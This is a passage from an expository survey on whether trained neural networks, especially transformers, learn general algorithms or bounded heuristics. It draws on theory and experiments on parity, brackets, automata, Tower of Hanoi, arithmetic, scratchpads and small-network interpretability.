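Other architectures have different limits. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives two code examples. One requires a model to track changes of state over n lines, and a transformer has too few layers to do this when n is large (given the same assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹). The other requires a model to look up an entry in a list of m bits. A transformer can look back at the list, but a recurrent network has a fixed-size memory, which is too small when m is large.

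### Counting ones

The shortcut for parity, which adds up the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd, takes a single layer at any given length. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the MLP has a group of four neurons for each possible total, and each group responds only to its own total and outputs that total's parity. A 100-bit string has 101 possible totals, from 0 to 100, so the MLP needs 404 neurons. This network is correct on every 100-bit string but has no entry for a total of 101. They note that neurons that compute a sine would remove the need for separate entries, because a wave that repeats every two numbers gives the parity of any total that the numerical precision can resolve. The description "it counts the 1s and reduces modulo 2" fits both networks, although only the first depends on a stored list with a largest total.

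Training on random strings fills such a lookup unevenly. In 100 random bits, the number of 1s averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. A total of 80 is six standard deviations above the mean and occurs about once in 2.4 billion strings, while Liu and colleagues trained each network on a few million at most. A network that learns this shortcut trains on many strings with totals from 35 to 65 and practically none with a total of 80, and random test strings would almost never reveal the gap.

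### What training found

Liu and colleagues trained transformers of the GPT-2 type on 19 automata, with random strings of length 100. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 16 and trained 20 networks for each combination. For every automaton, the best network at some depth got more than 99% of states right on new strings of the same kind. A selection, in percent:

| Automaton | Best of 20, 4 layers | Best, 8 layers | Best, 16 layers | Median, 8 layers | Median, 16 layers |
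| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line of nine positions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 84.9 | 99.3 |
| Two parities at once | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.4 | 59.3 |
| Four cups, all shuffles | 27.1 | 72.5 | 99.9 | 43.6 | 97.8 |
| Five cups, even shuffles only | 46.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Five cups, all shuffles | 19.7 | 51.8 | 99.9 | 37.6 | 99.1 |

The best runs show that ordinary training can find shortcuts, but the medians show that it often doesn't, even on a task as small as two parities. Accuracy is measured per symbol, so 99.1% on strings of 100 symbols means an average of nearly one wrong state per string.

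The depths needed in practice fit the theorems only loosely. The network reached 100% accuracy on even shuffles of five cups with seven layers, the number of pairing rounds for 100 moves, and 98.8% with six. Shuffles of four cups form a solvable group, so a fixed depth should be enough for any number of moves, but in practice they needed more layers than the even shuffles of five. Liu and colleagues point out that an automaton with more states also gives the network more informative labels to learn from, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

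To look for the gap that the lookup account predicts, they trained networks on 40-bit strings, half 1s on average, and changed the share of 1s at test time. Accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half. At 95%, the typical total is 38, which occurs in about one in 1.4 billion random training strings. Sorting the test strings by total showed the same pattern, but the networks did worse on low totals than on high ones. Low totals occur early in training strings, whereas in the test they occurred at the end. Randomly shifting the position labels during training substantially improved accuracy on low totals. So the lookup seems to have depended on the combination of total and position, which would have given it even more entries to fill.

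Accuracy also dropped sharply beyond length 40, both on parity and on brackets nested up to four deep. Randomly shifting positions reduced the drop but did not eliminate it, so unfamiliar positions caused only part of it.

An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate in these tests, up to length 128. So did a transformer that wrote the state to a scratchpad after each symbol and read it back, with attention biased towards recent tokens. Without the bias, the scratchpad did not improve accuracy on longer strings. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the network can leave what it has written unused and keep using its parallel method.

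### Brackets with and without a depth limit

Some of the earliest results on the limits of transformers concern brackets. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) first considered *hard attention*, in which each head attends to exactly one position. He proved that a hard-attention transformer with any fixed number of layers fails on parity and on balanced round brackets once strings are long enough.

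The proof shows that for any such network, it is possible to fix a small share of the symbols, say a tenth, so that the attention heads focus on them. The output then depends on at most c of the other symbols, where c doesn't grow with the length of the string. In a long enough string, most symbols therefore don't affect the output, and flipping one of them changes the parity without changing the network's answer. The proof for brackets also sets the first fifth of the string to "(" and the last fifth to ")", so that the symbols in the middle can still make the whole string balanced or unbalanced.

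Real transformers use *soft attention*, which spreads weight over many positions. Hahn's result is weaker for these networks. Changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final values by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. As strings get longer, the network's confidence on parity therefore approaches that of a guess, but it could still give the right answer every time. The bracket checker that averages +1s and −1s has the same weakness. Hahn explains that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, later built a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy, and used the rescaling step between layers to make it as confident as they liked.

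Hahn suggested that natural language might be easier to approximate than the formal languages of linguistic theory. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. They asked what a network needs to handle several types of bracket nested at most D deep, since people also limit how deeply they nest clauses. They found two quite different answers.

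One network has D + 1 layers. Each of the first D layers compares every unmatched bracket with the nearest unmatched bracket on either side and matches any two that form a pair. On "(()(()))", the first layer matches brackets 2 and 3, and 5 and 6. The second matches 4 and 7, and the third matches 1 and 8. The last layer checks that no bracket is left unmatched. With D = 3, the network rejects everything nested four deep, including balanced strings, but unlike the four-state device, it never accepts an unbalanced string. The first D layers are identical, so inserting one more copy lets the network handle one more level of nesting.

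The other network has two layers for any D. The first computes each position's depth by averaging and turns it into a direction on a circle, with a different direction for each depth from 0 to D + 1. The second attends to the most recent open bracket with the same direction. Raising D packs more directions into the same arc, and the guaranteed difference between neighbouring directions shrinks like 1/D². To handle deeper nesting, this network therefore needs finer arithmetic and sharper attention, and extra layers would not help. Yao and colleagues say that a version of it could in principle handle any depth if it also received the string's length, but that training might not find it.

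So two networks that give the same answers up to depth D would need different things to handle deeper nesting. Yao and colleagues did not test this. They trained transformers on strings of up to 700 brackets of eight types, nested up to ten deep, and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400 brackets with the same depth limit, so no test string had an eleventh level. Networks with two or more layers predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on the longer strings if each position was given as a single number proportional to its place in the string. They failed with the two standard ways of marking position. In further runs, with depth limits from 3 to 15, two-layer networks stayed above 94% accuracy on longer strings. Two layers can't remove ten levels of nesting one level at a time, so the two-layer networks were probably doing something closer to counting depth.

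### What theory predicts about learning

We can't reliably predict whether training will find a shortcut that works on longer inputs just from the fact that a shortcut exists. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes a set of tasks that all lie in TC⁰, so a fixed-depth transformer could in principle do every one of them, but on which trained transformers differ widely in how well they handle longer strings.

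A better predictor of whether a transformer will generalise to longer strings is whether the task can be written as a program in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count the positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. In tests, transformers generalised to longer strings on tasks that had a C-RASP program with positional operations and failed on tasks that had none. This also explains the persistent glitches that trained transformers show when they only have to remember the last bit written. Liu and colleagues have an exact one-layer construction for that task, so the glitches come from the solutions training produces, not from a shortage of layers.

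*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) adds that C-RASP covers brackets at every fixed limit on nesting depth, which fits the success of Yao and colleagues' networks on longer strings. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that deeper C-RASP programs can do strictly more than shallower ones, and its theory correctly predicted how many layers trained transformers needed to generalise on one family of tasks.

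### One set of weights for every length

Liu and colleagues' associative scan uses different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed that restriction with a *looped* transformer, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly. Their transformer runs a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times for a string of length n, then runs nine final layers. For any given finite automaton, a single set of weights can simulate it on strings of any length.

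If each layer may have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. So 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for up to 262,144. (Liu and colleagues need fewer layers because they simplify the transformer more.) Some set of weights can handle these lengths, and a better construction might handle longer strings with the same number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal then measured how far training gets. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on even shuffles of five objects, using 100 million strings of various lengths up to 1,024, and recorded the furthest position n at which the best network of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The number of layers d followed

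d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

Twelve layers therefore reach about 55 moves and 24 layers about 310. Each doubling of the length takes about five more layers. Increasing the width helps much less, since doubling it at six layers added only about seven moves.

The slope is close to the four layers per doubling in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, but it can't be universal. Liu and colleagues' best seven-layer network handled 100 even shuffles of five cups perfectly. Their inputs used only three different shuffles, while Merrill and Sabharwal's came from the whole set of 60, and combinations of a few shuffles may well be easier to learn.

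### Exact and bounded at once

An idealised 12-layer transformer can track five cups by combining moves in pairs, as in Liu and colleagues' proof. It gives the right arrangement for every string of up to 2^12 = 4,096 moves, without relying on any statistical pattern. On a longer string, the last position combines only the last 4,096 moves. If the moves are chosen at random from all 120 permutations, the moves before those cancel out one time in 120, and otherwise the answer is wrong.

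The same 12 layers would appear to do much better on the line of four positions. In a random sequence, the position reaches an end of the line long before 4,096 moves, and the earlier moves then no longer affect the result. Testing on random strings of 10,000 symbols would therefore reveal the limit on the cups but almost certainly not on the line.

As it stands, this network fits the definition of a bounded heuristic, even though its method is always correct within its range. The dispute is about what would happen with more layers. If layers are a resource, like paper for long multiplication, then the network has a general procedure but too few layers to carry it further. But each layer has its own weights, and the first twelve layers may not determine what the weights of a thirteenth should be.

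In the idealised network, the layers are nearly identical. Every layer combines two permutations in the same way, and only the look-back distance changes, doubling each time. A thirteenth layer would be a copy of the twelfth that looks back 4,096 positions instead of 2,048. An engineer adding it would also have to extend the position encoding, because the weights in Liu and colleagues' construction depend on the maximum length. Neither change adds information about cups, which seems enough to say that the longer version runs the same procedure. The case is clearer still for the network that matches brackets one level at a time, because its new layer is an exact copy.

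A trained network might differ from the idealised one, because ordinary training doesn't make layer 5 represent permutations in the same way as layer 6, or combine two of them by the same calculation. Each layer could have its own code for the 120 permutations and its own table for the 14,400 possible pairs. The network would then contain a separate rule for each round and no rule for a round beyond the last, like the grammar that has a different version of each rule for each level of nesting. Its inputs and outputs, and even a diagram of which positions exchange information, would look the same as the idealised network's.

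To try the extension, researchers could copy the part of a late layer that combines permutations, add the copy on top with its look-back doubled, and test the network on strings twice as long. If the layer's input and output encode permutations differently, the copy also needs a map that converts the output encoding back to the input encoding. Researchers should fit this map only on short strings and keep it too simple to combine permutations itself. Success would be good evidence that the layers carry out the same operation. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the copy might fail for unrelated reasons, such as the scale of its inputs.

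Some theorists attribute generality to a series of transformers rather than to any single one. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the idealised learning models behind C-RASP, in which a sequence of transformers is trained on longer and longer inputs and length generalisation means that the sequence converges on one algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal's line through 6 to 24 layers likewise describes a series of separately trained networks. The claim that transformers learn pairwise combination could be true of such a series even if no single network in it could be extended by hand.

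A looped network uses the same weights in every round, so extra rounds add running time but no new weights. This does not guarantee that the repeated step is accurate. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), a plain looped network got 46% on even shuffles of five objects and 39% on all shuffles at length 128, while another looped design got 98% and 99%. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, a looped transformer that ran once per symbol got every state right on 68% of five-object strings at length 40 and on none at length 1,000. An LSTM, which also applies one learned step repeatedly, fell from 99.9% to 86%.

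## Tests with longer inputs and with more computation

Knowing which procedures fit into a given number of layers doesn't tell a researcher which one a particular network uses. The cheapest way to investigate is to send the network inputs and study its answers. Five tests of this kind need no access to internal values, and each of them can mislead:

| Test | A general procedure predicts | A bounded heuristic predicts | What can mislead |
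| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer inputs | right answers until memory, time or precision runs out | failure past a fixed length, whatever the resources | output limits, unfamiliar positions, impossible items |
| Shape of the error curve | a decline that follows from the error rate per step | perfect scores, then collapse | noise that builds up also causes collapse |
| Rare intermediate values | no special trouble | errors on values that training seldom produced | rare values may need more precision |
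| Common and rare answers | equal accuracy for equal work | more errors on rare answers | a noisy procedure may fall back on likely answers |
| Extra steps | better answers without new instruction | little or no gain | the steps may bring in a new method |

### What an error curve can look like

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step comes out right with probability p regardless of the others, and one mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a right answer is then p^n. A network with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy does so about 90% of the time. From this formula, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length H at which success falls to a chosen level s:

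H = ln s / ln p.

If errors are independent, a network that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the two networks' accuracies would differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

A heuristic that works up to 50 steps and never beyond them scores 100% at step 50 and zero at step 51 (or the level of guessing, if the answer is yes or no). This would be easy to tell from a general procedure if general procedures always made independent slips. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that a language model's errors build up instead. In their account, the model gives a little attention to irrelevant tokens, the resulting error grows with the length of the task, and the answer changes only when the error passes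 a threshold. If the answer can go wrong in two directions and r is the noise rate, their formula for accuracy at length c becomes

1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares the four curves, with r set so that accuracy at 100 steps is 37%.

| | 10 steps | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% per step | 90% | 74% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% per step | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
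| Noise that builds up | 100% | 99% | 84% | 37% | 11% |
| Hard bound at 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The third system is nearly perfect at 30 steps and nearly useless at 200, although it follows the same procedure throughout.

A gradual decline doesn't prove that the network learned a general procedure either. A bag of heuristics might handle some inputs up to length 20 and others up to length 80. If the share of inputs it can handle at length n were 0.99^n, its average score would match the first row of the table exactly.

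Longer tasks may also contain harder steps. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose comparing success on the whole task with a prediction built from matched short stages. If each of ten stages succeeds 95% of the time, all ten should succeed about 60% of the time. They call the logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the actual rate the *horizon residual*. If the actual rate is 30%, the residual is ln 2, about 0.69. When the residual is near zero, ordinary errors are enough to explain the decline. A large residual means that something else is wrong, though it takes further experiments to identify the cause.

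### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. On Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote fewer thinking tokens, though they had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities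 that generalise.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that a model that reasons algorithmically should get worse gradually, while an abrupt collapse points to heuristics. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found abrupt drops. But they also give the chance of completing L moves as p^L, where p is the accuracy per move, and in the Tower of Hanoi L roughly doubles with each disk. At 99.9% accuracy per move, success would be 88% with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Plotted against the number of disks, this would look like a collapse, even though the model would be equally reliable on every move.

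But Claude's errors don't fit a constant rate. It solved five-disk puzzles almost every time, but with eight disks its first wrong move typically came at around move 40. A constant error rate that made half of the eight-disk attempts fail by move 40 would have let Claude solve only 58% of the five-disk puzzles. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The error rate per move seems to depend on the number of disks. A lack of precision could explain this, because a general procedure has more to keep track of at each move in a larger puzzle. Memorised solutions to small puzzles could also produce the same pattern.

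Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that one of the test's puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, so the models got zero on versions that cannot be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes, but they reply that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

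Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped early to keep their answers short. At about ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for twelve disks but not thirteen, so Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above twelve. The limit can't explain a wrong move at step 40 of 255, because a model that reaches the limit stops instead of making an illegal move.

In a few trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that they can state the procedure, which is a different ability from carrying it out over thousands of moves. Many textbooks print this program, so a model could also have reproduced it from memory.

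Shojaee and colleagues had also put the algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point as before. They took this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps. A model that already knew the algorithm but made mistakes carrying it out would show the same result, because the prompt would add nothing new. Raju and Netrapalli ran a stricter version, numbering the disks in random order so that memorised solutions would not help. They also supplied a rule for each move: the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counted from the right, gives the disk. (Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third disk.) When they asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk solution, accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and it closely followed their curve.

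The good fit doesn't prove that noise in attention is the cause. The curve has two adjustable parameters, and Raju and Netrapalli say that a version in which errors build up more slowly fits about as well. But the experiment shows that accuracy can collapse even when a model has nothing to discover.

Their curve didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition, which rose and fell erratically with length. When the prompt made Gemini follow one fixed digit-by-digit method, the curve did fit. They suspect that Gemini had been using different methods for different lengths. Either a bag of heuristics or a choice among several general procedures would produce this erratic pattern.

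### Single moves and long runs

If long runs cause the failures, a model should do well when it handles each move separately. *LEAD* (2026) describes a set-up for Hanoi in which the prompt supplies the strategy, and each call gives the model only the current position and asks for one move and the resulting position. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves, by using single-move calls and voting among several answers for each move.

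Voting is effective at removing random errors. If each answer is wrong one time in 1,000 and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong about once in 100 million, which leaves roughly a 1% chance of any error in a million moves. But voting can't correct a wrong rule, because the same rule would produce every vote. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can apply the Hanoi rule reliably to any position the puzzle produces. An outside program passed the position from one call to the next, so the model didn't produce the full solution alone.

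Newer models also do better at planning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at stacking blocks, another of Apple's puzzles, and still do well when the same problem is restated in abstract terms. A model that relied on familiar wording should have done worse on the restated version.

Models from autumn 2026 still do worse on longer problems, at least on some tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The decline was smallest when the same model worked through the coding tool Codex CLI. Without a comparison of the kind Peng and colleagues propose, it is hard to know how much of the decline occurs simply because longer sequences give a model more chances to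 fail.

### When the model already has the plan

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The models first had to answer without writing out any steps.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give that result, but the model's first-turn accuracy was well above that, so its accuracy per turn fell in later turns.

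The model's own mistakes were part of the reason. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with answers they chose, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, and they got steadily worse as the share of wrong answers increased. Smaller models had lost some accuracy by turn 100 even when all the earlier answers were right. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) likewise argues that p^n overestimates success on long runs because an error corrupts the text that later steps depend on. But this effect can't make flawless runs rarer, because a run stops being flawless at its first error. If flawless runs are rarer than p^n predicts, the steps must be getting harder while every answer is still right.

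Models that think before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. They could also do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors at a constant rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 |
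| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

The scores of these 2025 models differ by a factor of 18, though all of the models must have been more than 99.8% accurate per step on average. The difference in scores seems a poor reason to conclude that GPT-5 had a general procedure for adding and Gemini did not.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found a similar decline in models that followed written arithmetic procedures. On average, accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower with 95 steps than with five, and a model whose first answer was wrong hardly ever gave the right one later.

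### Multiplication

Multiplication provided some of the earliest evidence that language models rely on heuristics. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with numbers of up to four digits and at most nine single-digit multiplications per problem. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Neither training on worked solutions that showed every step nor continuing to train long after accuracy had levelled off helped with larger problems.

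They concluded that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they met in training. To predict which patterns a model would pick up, they measured how much some of the input X reveals about one digit Y of the answer:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H is uncertainty in the sense of information theory. The measure is 1 if X settles the digit and 0 if it reveals nothing. For example, 983 × 43 = 42,269, and the final 9 depends only on the final 3s. The first digits of the two numbers also give a fair idea of the first digit of the answer. The models often got these digits right when the rest was wrong.

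The training result is good evidence that GPT-3 hadn't learned a rule that carried over to longer numbers. The correct last digits are weaker evidence, because long multiplication also produces the last digit in one step but needs many more steps for the middle digits. A model that followed a general procedure but made random errors would therefore show the same pattern.

By 2026, models could multiply much longer numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models had more than 50% accuracy on numbers of up to eight digits, and that all the models failed at 15 digits. They were much better at adding numbers of the same length, so input length alone did not explain the failures. Long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit multiplications, and two 15-digit numbers take 225. A model that scored 50% at eight digits and had a constant error rate per single-digit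 multiplication would score about 9% at 15 digits. The additional multiplications could therefore explain most of the drop in accuracy.

A model's wrong answers can be more informative than its score. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave nearly 17,000 multiplications to small open models that had to answer without writing out any steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. It wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, and 93% of them had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. There is no reason to expect errors in ordinary long multiplication to preserve parity.

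One possible explanation is that the model learned a small table of combinations well and a larger one badly. Whether the tens digit is odd depends only on each number's remainder after division by 20, so the small table has 400 combinations. The digit itself depends on the last two digits of both numbers, so the larger table has 10,000. Relying on these tables would be a heuristic, but the small one would give the right answer for numbers of any length. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma models, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

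### Rare carries and rare answers

A test can also use short inputs that cause something unusual partway through the calculation, like the rare totals of 1s that exposed the parity networks. When two numbers are added, a carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. For eight-digit numbers, a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the other seven occurs about once in 20 million random sums. Random testing would almost never expose a network that checks only seven columns to the right for a carry, but 99,999,999 + 1 would expose it immediately.

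Such a failure can come from limited precision rather than a missing rule. Bolton and colleagues describe earlier work by Wen and others on ten-digit addition, in which errors clustered where a running estimate of the carry was close to a whole number. To estimate the carry into a column, you add the digits in each column to its right, divide the nearest sum by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and total the results. For the leftmost column of 4,995 + 5,004, this gives 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999, so nothing carries. For 4,995 + 5,005 it gives exactly 1, so a 1 carries. A network that estimated carries this way would need ten times the precision for each extra column a carry might pass through. Like the noisy bracket counter, it could have a general method and still fail on rare inputs.

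Another test compares accuracy on common and rare answers, since a general procedure's accuracy should not depend on how often an answer appears on the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although both required the same steps. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 did much better on rare cases but was still more accurate on likely answers.

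This shows that GPT-4 was not simply shifting letters, though it may still have been able to. A model that shifts letters unreliably might use likely words to guess the letters it is unsure of, as a person uses the rest of a word to guess a smudged letter. If so, the difference in accuracy between common and rare answers should shrink when the model writes out each letter, because it would have less to guess. Comparisons of plausible and implausible sentence pairs are ambiguous in the same way.

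Comparisons between tasks are harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that Claude could complete 31 moves of Hanoi but not 11 moves of River Crossing, and suggested as a reason that the web contains few large River Crossing puzzles. Lawsen attributes the difference to the fact that each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. Both explanations could be true. A fair test of familiarity would compare a familiar and an unfamiliar version of the same puzzle, as with the disguised blocks.

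### Extra steps as pencil and paper

Miller and Chomsky argued that people who do better with pencil and paper, without further teaching, must already have had the rule. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a scratchpad. In the study by Sinha and colleagues, even the largest model could not add more than six numbers in one turn when it had to answer directly. Writing out the steps raised that limit considerably with the same weights. R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100 steps, but it had extra training in how to use its scratchpad, so comparing it with DeepSeek-V3 isolates the effect of the scratchpad less well.

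Results also depend on which steps the scratchpad leaves out. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model learned to break 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40 = 36,000. It got the separate products right and could add two numbers almost perfectly, but it scored 0% on complete problems, where the format required it to sum as many as nine products in one step. The paper attributes the failure to the small number of layers. That may be right, but fixed-depth circuits can add many numbers at once, so the model may only have failed to learn how. A scratchpad with a running total would test this.

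Theory helps to explain why some scratchpads work on longer inputs and others don't. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations a transformer can easily learn. With a scratchpad, the program only has to produce the next token from the text so far. Ordinary addition is difficult because the model has to find matching digits in two long numbers and work out carries from digits it hasn't added yet. When the researchers labelled the digits and had the model write the answer from right to left, trained transformers could add longer numbers than those in their training data. Researchers can use C-RASP, the counting language from the previous section, to make similar predictions and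 to prove that a task has no C-RASP program.

This may be why worked solutions did not help GPT-3 in the experiment by Dziri and colleagues. The solutions showed every step, but the model still had to find the right digits in a longer text than it had seen before. Raju and Netrapalli found something similar in a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When prompted to rewrite numbers as polynomials, with a power of x marking each digit's place, it multiplied more accurately than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

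It is hard to say whether Flash already had the procedure. The labels made digits easier to find, but the prompt also prescribed a method, which is more like teaching. A scratchpad gives the clearest evidence of an existing procedure when the weights stay the same, the prompt doesn't describe the method, and the improvement extends to lengths that the examples don't cover. Even then, the model and its scratchpad carry out the procedure together, and a single forward pass may contain only the rule for one step.

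Tests on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, avoid the problem of hints in the prompt. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play the game, then let it run for extra steps before its first move. It solved more levels, even though the board stayed the same and it received no hints. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*. They also found that the network sometimes paced in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more steps to compute before committing itself.

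The improvement from waiting is good evidence that the network computes something over several steps that helps it choose its moves, since a network that simply reacted to the board would gain nothing from waiting. It doesn't show that the computation would solve every level given enough time, because a search limited to ten pushes ahead could also benefit from a few extra steps. The useful measurement is whether performance on harder levels keeps improving as the number of steps increases.

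### A memory that someone can enlarge

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* describes a machine whose memory can grow while its program stays the same. A small trained network, the controller, reads one symbol at a time and stores records in an external memory, each filed under the current reading of a clock. The controller can turn the clock forwards or backwards but has no access to the reading itself. It can retrieve only the most recent record filed under the current reading. To reverse a string, it turns the clock forward once for each symbol it reads and back once for each symbol it writes.

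A learner that stored symbols by numbered position would first encounter position 41 in a string of 41 symbols, and its training would not determine what to do there. The clock-based method for reversing strings involves only eight different situations, and all of them occur in strings of two symbols. The paper proves that for learners restricted in this way, there is a finite training length such that any learner correct up to that length is correct on every input its memory can hold.

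The researchers trained the machine on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 500. Of the 30 runs that learned their task at the training lengths, 27 also worked on the longer strings. Of 19 LSTM runs, 12 worked on the longer strings, all on tasks that need no growing memory. None of 19 transformer runs did. The comparison favours the machine because its designers built the memory and it had to learn only the controller.

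They then replaced the clocks without retraining the controller. A clock with L different readings can tell apart only L moments, so a machine that reverses n random bits should get the first L right and guess the rest. Its accuracy should be

(L + ½(n − L)) / n.

With a clock of 60 readings, the formula gives scores of 100% at length 60, 80% at length 100 and 56% at length 500. The measured scores differed from these values by 0.27 percentage points on average. With a clock of about 1.06 million readings, the same controllers reversed strings of a million symbols without error, including those trained on at most five symbols.

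This machine follows a general rule, even though with the small clock it scores perfectly up to a sharp limit and then fails, as a bounded heuristic would. The proof is that enlarging the memory, and changing nothing else, moves the limit.

The paper also tests for dependence on position without long inputs. The researchers gave some controllers a count of the steps so far, then added a constant to the count on strings of 31 to 40 symbols. On reversal, duplication and stack tasks, at most 0.05% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 was 100%. On modular arithmetic, 33 to 55% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29 and 67%. A similar test would work on a transformer that encodes absolute positions, but one that encodes only the distance between tokens would pass even if it had learned to rely on distances that never exceeded 40, because adding a constant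 to every position leaves those distances unchanged.

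## Reverse-engineering small networks trained on one task

The clock-based memory machine is fairly easy to understand because people designed most of it. Researchers can sometimes also work out the method an ordinary trained network uses, if the network is small and does only one simple task.

Researchers who reverse-engineer small networks have a favourite task, modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. (a + b) mod P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. Only 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions exist, so they could train the network on 30% of them and test it on all the others. It eventually got nearly all of those right too. Since they had tested every input outside the training set,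 the remaining question was how the network did it.

### How adding angles adds numbers

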